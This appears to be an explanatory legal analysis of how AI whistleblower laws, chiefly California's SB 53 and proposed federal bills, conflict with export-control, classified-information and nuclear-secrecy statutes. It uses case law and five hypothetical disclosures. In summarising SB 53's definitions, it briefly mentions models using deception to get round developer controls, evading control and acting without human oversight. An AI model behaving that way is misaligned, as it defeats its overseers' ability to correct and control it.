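# Conflicts between AI whistleblower statutes and federal secrecy and export law

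## The AI whistleblower laws and the federal secrecy and export rules they meet

AI whistleblower laws protect people who work on advanced artificial intelligence when they report danger or lawbreaking at their company. California enacted one, SB 53, in September 2025. A broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025. But the export rules, the rules on classified information and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 make it an offence to give certain technical information to people not authorized to receive it, and Congress wrote none of them with the staff of AI companies in mind. An employee who reports that a model can help someone build a weapon may want to hand over such information as proof. It is unsettled whether SB 53 or the federal bill would protect an employee who does so.

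Private research can produce sensitive material unintentionally. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two leading US AI developers, disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not report that the government had classified anything. An employee who thought either company was handling the matter badly would still have to consider carefully whom to tell and how much to show.

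### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is mainly a transparency law. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. It also adds whistleblower provisions to the state's Labor Code (sections 1107 to 1107.2). These bind any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents one.

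A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That is a narrower group than it may sound. The Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), where this causes death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
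- loss of control of a model, where someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test meant to elicit it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The definition of a covered employee depends on responsibility for the risk. It plainly includes someone who tests models for weapons knowledge, but probably not an engineer who maintains the training data and happens to discover that a model has such knowledge. It excludes independent contractors.

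The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency chapter or that a catastrophic risk arising from its work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

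A risk from information that a model outputs does not count if the public can already get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model. Export rules do not cover most published information. So a protected report about a model's weapons knowledge almost by definition concerns non-public knowledge, which federal controls restrict most heavily. The report itself need not contain that knowledge, and much of the later argument depends on whether it does.

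A covered employee may report to the California Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The Legislature did not define "federal authority", and the phrase could cover anything from the FBI to a congressional committee. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers or the general public.

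Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates, must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. A good-faith belief in the danger is enough to make a report. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. The sharing requirement has no exception for directors who are foreign nationals.

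California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may pass reports they receive to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Staff who are not covered employees rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports to a government or law enforcement agency, or to a manager or colleague with power to act, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a breach of federal, state or local law. The engineer who maintains the training data could therefore report that the company had published a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, but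 could not rely on section 1102.5 to report a grave but lawful risk. Section 1102.5 also does not stop employers from acting against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the technical detail of a frontier model is very often a trade secret. Section 1107.1, which protects covered employees, has no such exception.

### What the federal bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is broader in almost every respect. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Senate bill would protect any "covered individual", which means a current or former employee or independent contractor in any job. The employer could be anyone in interstate business who pays the individual for work, not just a frontier developer or other AI developer.

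Such a person could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability", or conduct they reasonably believe to be one. An AI violation is any breach of federal law or regulation connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.

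Reports under both definitions can involve controlled information, perhaps more directly than reports under SB 53. If a company illegally exports technology while developing AI, that is an AI violation, and the person who reports it may have to describe the technology. A precise description of a security vulnerability would help a thief as much as the official who wants it fixed.

Under the bill, an individual could report to the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General, to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, the individual could report to a supervisor or to anyone working there who the individual reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. The bill does not limit "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal bodies, so the California Attorney General's office would seem to qualify. The bill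 would protect only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and the effect of that wording is open to dispute.

### Export rules

The Commerce Department issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. 4801 onward. They cover commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, and it can be transferred by email or in conversation. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on what the information is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Sending technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing it inside the United States to a foreign person, broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Lawyers call the second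 kind a deemed export. For example, showing a controlled document to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco can require the same licence as sending it to France.

An order to Anthropic in June 2026 raised the question of how far these rules reach into AI companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and announced that the company was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted those employees for Mythos 5. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce dropped the whole requirement on 30 June, including for deemed exports. It did so after the company agreed to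 security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. From 12 to 26 June, therefore, the order required a licence before a safety researcher at Anthropic could give a foreign colleague access to Mythos 5 to confirm a problem.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, pointed out that Commerce had previously sought to control model weights but never a model as such. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside. In November 2026 Commerce removed the separate export classification for AI model weights, as Morrison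 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained. But Commerce has shown that it will act by letter against a single company, and its control list still covers other things an AI developer may hold, such as technology for producing advanced chips or certain pathogens.

Military technology has its own rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department issues under 22 U.S.C. 2778. They cover the weapons, services and technical data on the US Munitions List. Most AI work falls outside them, but a model built for a weapons system may be covered.

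To convict someone of a crime under the EAR or ITAR, the government must prove that the person acted willfully, which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Neither statute requires willfulness for civil penalties, so an honest mistake about a recipient's immigration status is not a crime but can still lead to a fine. Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, Commerce may fine a person $300,000 per EAR violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Title 22 sets the equivalent penalty for ITAR violations at $1.2 million or twice the value. Agencies adjust both dollar amounts for inflation. The EAR also prohibits causing, aiding or permitting someone else's violation.

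### Classified information

Classified information is information that officials keep secret under an executive order because its release could harm national security. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A company's private research is therefore not classified merely because it is dangerous. It may become classified once the company works under a government contract or the government otherwise takes control of the research. Employees with security clearances may well also handle classified material from government customers.

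The main criminal provision is 18 U.S.C. 793, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, which is part of the Espionage Act. It applies to information "relating to the national defense", which overlaps with classified information but is not identical to it. Some subsections require a purpose of obtaining defence information, together with intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Under the subsections that usually matter to a leaker, a person commits the offence by willfully passing the material to someone not entitled to receive it. If the material is information rather than a document or object, the person must also have reason to believe that it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Those subsections do not require a wish to do harm or list a wish to prevent harm as a defence.

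Section 798, in the same chapter of the U.S. Code, *Espionage and Censorship* (2018), is narrower but stricter. It criminalises knowingly and willfully publishing classified information about codes, cryptographic systems or communications intelligence, or giving it to an unauthorised person. The government need not show that the disclosure was likely to injure anyone. A person may give such information to a regular committee of either house of Congress on lawful demand, but this exception does not obviously cover an employee who approaches a committee unasked. If the government were to classify cryptographic findings like those of December 2026, section 798 might be the closest fit, since federal agencies rely on much of the same cryptography as everyone else.

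### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act governs nuclear information separately. Section 2014(y) of Title 42 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. Specialists call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The definition doesn't require the data to come from the government, so on its face it covers a weapon design that an AI model works out in a private laboratory. Because such a design would be the best evidence that a model can help design a nuclear weapon, this is the secrecy regime that SB 53's reference to nuclear weapons most directly involves.

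Two offences are relevant, and the government must prove very different things for each. Section 2274 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*, makes it a crime to disclose such data with intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that the data will be used to do either. An employee who writes to a state official hoping to stop a weapon would rarely meet either condition.

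Section 2277 requires no such intent. A person violates it by knowingly communicating Restricted Data while knowing or having reason to believe that the data is Restricted Data and that the recipient has no authority to receive it. The section covers only present and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees, and the employees of those contractors and licensees. The contractor may be a contractor of any federal agency, so an AI company that sells its services to one would seem to bring its whole staff within the section, including those who have never worked on a government project. Acquiring the data is also a crime under section 2275 (*Receipt of Restricted Data*) if the recipient intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and section 2277 applies to anyone who conspires to receive it.

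The maximum criminal penalties for an individual vary widely:

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Wilful EAR violation, 50 U.S.C. 4819 | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Wilful ITAR violation, 22 U.S.C. 2778 | 20 years and $1 million |
| Disclosing national defence information, 18 U.S.C. 793 | 10 years and a fine |
| Disclosing classified cryptographic or communications intelligence information, 18 U.S.C. 798 | 10 years and a fine |
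| Disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, 42 U.S.C. 2274(a) | Life and $100,000 |
| Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe in such use, 42 U.S.C. 2274(b) | 10 years and $50,000 |
| Knowing disclosure by federal staff, contractors and the others listed, 42 U.S.C. 2277 | $12,500, no prison |

The general fines statute (18 U.S.C. 3571) usually allows a fine of up to $250,000 for a felony, even where the provision creating the offence sets a smaller fine or none. The Restricted Data offence a whistleblower is most likely to commit carries the lightest penalty in the table, while a wilful breach of the commercial export rules can be punished by up to twenty years in prison.

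### Punishment by the employer and punishment by the government

SB 53 and the federal bill both protect against retaliation by limiting what an employer may do, and their remedies are against the employer. Under SB 53, a covered employee who sues must show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The court can order temporary relief during the case and can award legal fees. Under the federal bill, an individual would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An individual who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and damages.

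Immunity means that a person cannot be held civilly or criminally liable for a given disclosure. Congress has granted immunity for certain confidential disclosures of trade secrets, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill grants it for disclosures of any kind of secret.

Suppose a covered employee sends export-controlled technology to a lawyer in the California Attorney General's office whom she knows to be a foreign person, without the licence that she knows the law requires. Her company dismisses her, she sues under SB 53, and the court orders the company to take her back. The order binds the company, but the federal prosecutor was not a party to the case and can charge her with a wilful export violation the following week. Her victory would be no defence. Employees can face charges for some other offences much longer after the event, since the U.S. Code gives prosecutors ten years to bring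 a charge under section 793 or section 2274. Conversely, if Congress gave her only immunity from prosecution, the company could still dismiss her.

### Five test cases

The following hypothetical reports show separately how a disclosure's content, its recipient and the applicable regime could make it unlawful. In each, the sender is a US citizen and a covered employee of a large frontier developer in California that also holds a federal contract. She has reasonable cause to believe that one of the company's models poses a catastrophic risk. In the hypotheticals that involve controlled material, the control is valid, any transfer to a foreign person requires a licence and nobody has obtained one. In practice, the status of AI material is often in dispute, as it was with the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

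1. **A warning without controlled detail, to the California Attorney General.** The employee writes that the model gave testers expert-level help with a biological weapon and that managers chose to release it regardless. She attaches no test outputs and describes no technique.

2. **Export-controlled technology, to a US-citizen lawyer in the Attorney General's office.** This time she attaches the outputs, which contain technology that the EAR control. The lawyer works in California and opens the file there.

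3. **The same technology, through the company's internal channel, to a director who is a foreign person.** The employee uploads the outputs to the anonymous reporting system. At the end of the quarter the company shares the report with its directors, as SB 53 requires, and one of them is a foreign person. Here the company makes the release, but the employee may have helped to cause it, and she may not know who sits on the board or what passports they hold.

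4. **Restricted Data, to the California Attorney General.** The model has produced a workable element of a nuclear weapon design, and the employee sends it to the state as evidence. The lawyer who opens it is a US citizen without federal authority to receive Restricted Data.

5. **Restricted Data, to the Energy Department's inspector general.** The employee sends the same design to the official who investigates wrongdoing in the department that now runs the US nuclear weapons programme. The inspector general is a federal authority for the purposes of SB 53, and some of the office's staff hold the right clearance. Whether the particular person who opens her message is one of them, and whether she used a system approved for nuclear secrets, she may have no way of knowing.

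## The view that a disclosure that breaks federal law gets no protection

Suppose Congress passed the federal bill as it stands, and an AI company then dismissed an employee for sending Restricted Data to a state official. The company could argue that the bill protects only a "lawful act" and that her disclosure was a crime. It would make no difference how grave the danger was or how much good the report did. This defence would work only under the federal proposals, since California's SB 53 has no such limit. It also concerns only punishment by the employer, not prosecution.

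### The phrase and its place in the bill

Section 3(a) of the U.S. Senate bill says an employer may not discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against an employee "because of any lawful act done by the covered individual". It then lists three kinds of protected act: reporting to the government, taking part in an investigation or proceeding, and reporting inside the company. Because the quoted phrase comes before the list, all three kinds of act must be lawful to be protected, whether the employee reports to Congress, to a state official or within the company.

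The bill's reasonable-belief standard does not obviously help the employee either. It protects her if she reasonably believes that the conduct she reports is an AI violation or a security vulnerability, even if she is wrong. But the standard applies to her belief about her employer's conduct, and nothing in section 3(a) extends it to her belief that her own conduct is lawful. For example, an employee might send export-controlled technology to a supervisor she reasonably but wrongly believes to be a US citizen. Her mistake would not be a crime, but Commerce could still fine her for it, so on a literal reading, sending the technology was not a lawful act.

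The bill's sponsor has described it in terms that fit this view. In Office of Sen. Grassley's *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, he spoke of protecting people who make a "legally protected disclosure" and denied that the bill was about ending companies' rights to confidentiality. An interview is weak evidence of what a statute means, and he was discussing non-disclosure agreements, not nuclear secrets. But he did not suggest that the bill would protect disclosures that other federal laws forbid.

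### The argument for taking "lawful" at face value

Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. If a disclosure that is itself a federal offence can still be a lawful act, it is hard to see what "lawful" excludes. Export law makes this argument especially hard for an employee to answer. The detailed controls are in regulations, but the Export Control Reform Act itself, in a section headed "Unlawful acts" (50 U.S.C. 4819), makes it unlawful to violate any regulation, order or licence issued under the Act. The employee would have to persuade a court that the same act was unlawful under section 4819 and lawful under the whistleblower law.

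Congress has also denied protection to rule-breakers in the nuclear field. Section 5851 of Title 42 protects nuclear workers, including employees of Energy Department contractors, who report safety violations, but subsection (g) excludes an employee who, without direction from the employer, "deliberately causes a violation" of the Atomic Energy Act. The aviation whistleblower statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121, similarly excludes people who deliberately cause a breach of air safety requirements. A nuclear worker who knowingly gave Restricted Data, such as a weapon design, to someone not authorized to receive it would therefore seem to lose the protection of section 5851. It would be odd if Congress meant to be more generous to an AI worker who disclosed the same design.

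Employers also have federal duties. The rules for contractors that hold classified material (32 CFR part 117) require them to apply a graduated scale of discipline to employees who break security requirements. Commerce can fine a company for an unlicensed release even if nobody meant to break the law. If a whistleblower statute forced the company to reinstate, with double back pay, someone who had knowingly released controlled technology, it would penalise the company for doing what other federal rules call for. The lawful-act limit prevents that conflict.

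Defenders of this view can add that it harms the public less than it seems to. The employee in the first test case, who warns the California Attorney General without attaching any test outputs, keeps her protection, and officials with the right authority can then demand the evidence from the company. This argument is strong when officials believe her and have the expertise to follow up, but weaker otherwise. Officials can easily dismiss a bare claim that a model can design a weapon, and the material that would make it credible may be what she can't lawfully send.

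### Where Congress found the phrase

"Lawful act" is standard wording in this field, and Grassley has worked with it for forty years. He was the chief Senate sponsor of the 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Those amendments added 31 U.S.C. 3730(h), which forbids retaliation for "lawful acts" done to further such a suit. Congress later extended the section to other efforts to stop fraud.

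The closer model is section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, at 18 U.S.C. 1514A, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. It bars retaliation "because of any lawful act done by the employee" to provide information to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The federal bill uses the same phrase, with "covered individual" in place of "employee". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), a policy analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues for two advocacy groups, names Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy as the Sarbanes-Oxley provision's original authors. Congress also used the same words in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

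In a section-by-section analysis that he placed in the Congressional Record in July 2002, Leahy explained that the provision protected only lawful acts and so would not cover illegal ones, such as the improper public disclosure of trade secrets. This is probably the best historical evidence for the strict view, because Leahy helped write the model provision and treated "lawful" as a real limit on disclosures. However, his example involved disclosure to the public, so it does not settle what happens when an employee gives forbidden information to an official whom the statute lists as a proper recipient.

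### Employees who took or leaked documents

Courts have mostly decided the leading cases about employees and confidential documents on grounds other than whether the disclosure was unlawful. This suggests that the strict view is not settled law.

Mary Cafasso worked on technology transfer at a defence contractor. After learning that the company was eliminating her job, she copied about eleven gigabytes of its files. She later sued under the False Claims Act, and the company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for the company. The court saw some merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers who break such agreements, but it did not decide whether to adopt one. Any exception would require her to show that taking the documents was reasonably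 necessary to her claim, and she had taken files wholesale. The dispute over the documents was a contract case, so the court did not have to interpret "lawful acts".

*Cafasso* is also the closest of these cases to government secrecy. The files Cafasso took included sensitive government information and at least one patent application under a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention for national security reasons. Violating such an order can be a crime. The court mentioned the application when describing how much she had taken, but did not consider whether the secrecy order changed her rights as a whistleblower.

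In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the same court dealt with two auditors who had complained internally about Boeing's controls over its computer systems and then gave information to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*. Boeing dismissed them, and they sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. They lost because the statute protects disclosures only to federal agencies, Congress and people with suitable authority inside the company. The auditors argued that a press story could cause information to reach the government, but the court refused to read the statute that broadly. It therefore did not need to rule on whether the leak was "lawful". The federal bill has a similar list of recipients, so a leak to the press would presumably be unprotected too, whatever it contained.

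*Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011) is the closest case on this question. Matthew Vannoy worked on his employer's expense reimbursement system, complained about how the company ran it, and submitted a whistleblower claim to the Internal Revenue Service. He had sent company documents that included colleagues' Social Security numbers to his personal email account, and Celanese dismissed him. An administrative law judge at the Labor Department ruled for the company without a hearing. The department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in Sarbanes-Oxley cases, reversed the ruling. It saw a clear tension between company confidentiality policies and the whistleblower programmes that Congress had created. The Board sent the case back for a hearing on what kind of information Vannoy had taken and whether the way he transferred it was protected under the Act.

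So the board treated the lawfulness of the transfer as something to examine on the facts and did not accept that breaking a confidentiality policy was enough to end the claim. Other tribunals have been stricter. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), also a contract dispute, a federal court in Virginia held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not excuse a former employee who had kept company documents in breach of his agreement, and said that the Act was not a licence to steal.

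These decisions do not directly support the strict view, because none of the employees lost on the ground that giving information to a listed recipient was an unlawful act. But they don't refute it either. A court can readily decline to enforce a private confidentiality agreement that hides fraud, but it has far less room to set aside a criminal statute. No court appears to have decided, in a reported case, whether giving export-controlled technology, classified information or Restricted Data to a listed recipient is a "lawful act", so the first AI employee to raise the question would be arguing mainly from the statutory text.

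### The reply from the air marshal's case

One Supreme Court decision, *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), supports opponents of the strict view. In July 2003, shortly after briefing its air marshals on a possible hijacking plot, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told them that it was cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas. Robert MacLean, a marshal, thought this was dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the TSA reversed the decision. When the TSA later learned that MacLean was the source, it fired him for revealing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified information that its regulations protected.

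MacLean relied on 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), the main whistleblower protection for federal employees, which excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". The government argued that the TSA regulations counted as law. The Court disagreed, by seven votes to two. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section, so "law" alone evidently meant only statutes. The statute behind the regulations did not prohibit the disclosure either, because it required the agency to issue rules against disclosures that the agency judged harmful to transport security, which left the agency to choose what to prohibit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that a statute ordering an agency to forbid something was itself a prohibition.

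An AI employee could argue by analogy that "lawful" refers only to statutes, so a report that breaches export regulations is still lawful. The federal bill also contains a contrast somewhat like the one in *MacLean*. It defines an AI violation as a violation of "Federal law, including rules and regulations", but its lawful-act limit does not mention regulations.

The analogy between *MacLean* and an export case is not very strong. In *MacLean*, the Supreme Court was interpreting a narrow exclusion that used the word "specifically", and "lawful act" is broader. The Court had held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that properly issued regulations ordinarily have the force of law, and it departed from that assumption in *MacLean* only because of the contrast within section 2302. The AI bill's wording supports such a departure less clearly, since "including" suggests that its drafters thought of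 regulations as part of federal law. Export regulations are also harder to separate from their statute than the TSA's were, because section 4819 expressly makes it unlawful to violate them. The analogy has some support, however, because Commerce chooses which technology to control, much as the TSA chose which information was sensitive.

The decision does not help an employee who discloses Restricted Data, because the restriction is in the Atomic Energy Act itself, not in regulations. In the fourth test case, an employee sends a nuclear weapon design to the California Attorney General. If that is an offence under section 2277, she has broken a statute, and her disclosure would fall within even the narrow exclusion that the Court applied to MacLean. Much the same is true of classified information. Sections 793 and 798 of Title 18 are statutes, and section 2302(b)(8) separately excludes information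 that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for defence or foreign policy reasons.

A better argument for the employee does not rely on *MacLean*. "Lawful" might refer mainly to how she got the information, which would exclude someone who hacks a colleague's account or breaks into an office. The SEC's rules on whistleblower rewards make a roughly similar distinction (17 CFR 240.21F-4). They do not count information as the whistleblower's own if a US court has determined that he or she obtained it in a way that violated criminal law. This reading keeps "lawful" from being redundant. It also avoids the harsh result of an employee losing protection over an honest mistake about a supervisor's citizenship. Under the nuclear statute, a worker loses protection only for a deliberate violation, and it is hard to see why Congress would want a stricter rule for commercial technology than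 for nuclear safety.

Section 3(a) applies "lawful act" to "providing information", which is the act that the export and secrecy laws forbid. A court might well relax this limit for accidental or purely civil breaches. But for a knowing disclosure that is a crime, the strict view is probably the correct reading of the bill's text.

### Reports that mix a lawful warning with unlawful attachments

The strict view tends to treat a report as a single act, either lawful or unlawful, but many real reports would combine lawful and unlawful disclosures. An employee might write a two-page warning that would be lawful on its own and attach a file that contains controlled technology. If the company dismisses her, a court has to decide which part of the message led to the dismissal.

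The bill's burden of proof could help her here. The U.S. Senate text uses the burdens in 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which also apply to Sarbanes-Oxley claims and resemble those in SB 53. She has to show only that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, and she then wins unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant does not have to show that the employer acted with retaliatory intent. Under the same rules, an AI company's employee could argue that her lawful warning contributed to her dismissal, whether or not the attachment was protected.

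She might still lose. A company that normally dismisses people for serious breaches of export or security rules could point to that practice, which might well satisfy the standard. But a company that had tolerated careless handling of the same files until someone complained would have a much harder time. The employer's treatment of other staff is therefore important evidence, and an unlawful attachment need not defeat the whole claim.

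Someone must also decide whether the attachment was controlled. Because the lawful-act limit is part of the definition of protected activity, the employee would probably have to prove that her disclosure was lawful. Her complaint would go first to the Labor Department, which has no special knowledge of export classification or nuclear secrecy. The department's record under Sarbanes-Oxley gives some reason for concern. Gitau and colleagues recall that Leahy and Grassley complained in 2010 that its narrow readings of the Act had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and Congress then amended the law to cover subsidiaries. The lawful-act limit would give employers another preliminary ground for seeking dismissal of a complaint, and an employee might have to discuss the attachment's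 sensitive contents to contest it.

Supporters of the bill have paid little attention to the lawful-act limit. In their summary of recommended changes, Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to cover violations of state AI law, add penalties for retaliation and protect visa-dependent staff, among other things, but they do not propose changing "lawful act". They would also protect disclosures to the public where official reporting has failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Unless Congress changed the opening words of section 3(a), the lawful-act limit would apply to those disclosures too.

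### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft

A second federal proposal keeps the limit and adds a complication. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dated 2 June 2026. Its whistleblower provision, section 113, follows the federal bill closely in its procedure and remedies, and it too protects only "any lawful act". (Another part of the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years.)

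The draft protects a much narrower range of reports than the federal bill. Section 113 defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law or related regulations in the development, deployment or operation of AI. The draft drops the federal bill's protection for reports of security vulnerabilities and of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the protection for reports of danger the federal bill's defining feature, because many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal.

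The draft may bring some of that protection back indirectly. After AI violations, section 113 adds "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b), the federal employees' statute at issue in *MacLean*. Paragraph (8) covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and abuse of authority. But its limits vary with the recipient:

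| Recipient of a federal employee's disclosure | What paragraph (8) excludes |
|---|---|
| Anyone, including the press | Disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits; information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret |
| The Special Counsel (who investigates reprisals against federal staff), an agency's inspector general, or an official whom the agency head has designated | Neither of those categories |
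| Congress | Classified information, unless the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods |

Paragraph (9) protects people who file complaints, testify, cooperate with an inspector general or refuse an order that would require them to break the law. Cooperation with an inspector general must be "in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so cooperation that breaks secrecy rules may not be protected. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect employees who refuse unlawful orders or lawfully assist another person's disclosure. The draft's reference to paragraph (9) might provide at least part of that protection.

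It is unclear how this would apply to a private company. Section 2302 protects employees of federal agencies and applicants for federal jobs, so on a literal reading no one at an AI developer makes a disclosure "under" paragraph (8). A court would probably reject that reading, because it would give the words borrowed from section 2302 almost no effect, and ask instead whether the disclosure would qualify if a federal employee had made it.

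Even then, the result can be read in two ways. An employee could argue that paragraph (8) defines "lawful disclosure" for this purpose. In the fifth test case, where she sends a nuclear weapon design to the Energy Department's inspector general, she would point out that neither exclusion applies to an inspector general. In a case that involved only export regulations, she could rely on *MacLean*. Her employer would reply that section 113 uses "lawful" twice, once at the start of the sentence and again before "disclosure", and that a disclosure must be lawful in its own right before paragraph (8) applies. On that reading, the federal statute's exclusions apply in addition to the draft's own.

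The employer's reading fits the text better, and the sponsors' own description supports it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 113 as protecting workers for "lawfully reporting" a violation of federal AI law. But the employee's reading is reasonable, and a court could adopt it, particularly for a report to an inspector general, where Congress has already decided that federal employees should have the widest protection. Neither reading would help an employee who sends a nuclear weapon design to the California Attorney General. The exclusions still apply when the recipient is a state, and if section 2277 covers her disclosure, a statute prohibits it.

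### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Senate sent the federal bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions when Grassley introduced it in May 2025. *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, lists it as still in committee, with no hearings or other activity. The Office of Sen. Coons (2025) named Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu as sponsors of the House companion, so Obernolte has backed both the broader whistleblower bill and the narrower provision in the draft.

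The annual defence bill has looked like the quickest route to enactment, since Congress passes one every year. On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted Senate amendment 6115 to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Record (2026) lists more than 370 amendments for that day, including this one. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call it up later but it had not won any vote. Sayidali and colleagues describe it as nearly identical to the federal bill. If so, it presumably has the same lawful-act limit. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, though the federal bill already covers them.

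By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Congress was still weighing additions to it on 3 December (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). There is no sign that either chamber had adopted amendment 6115.

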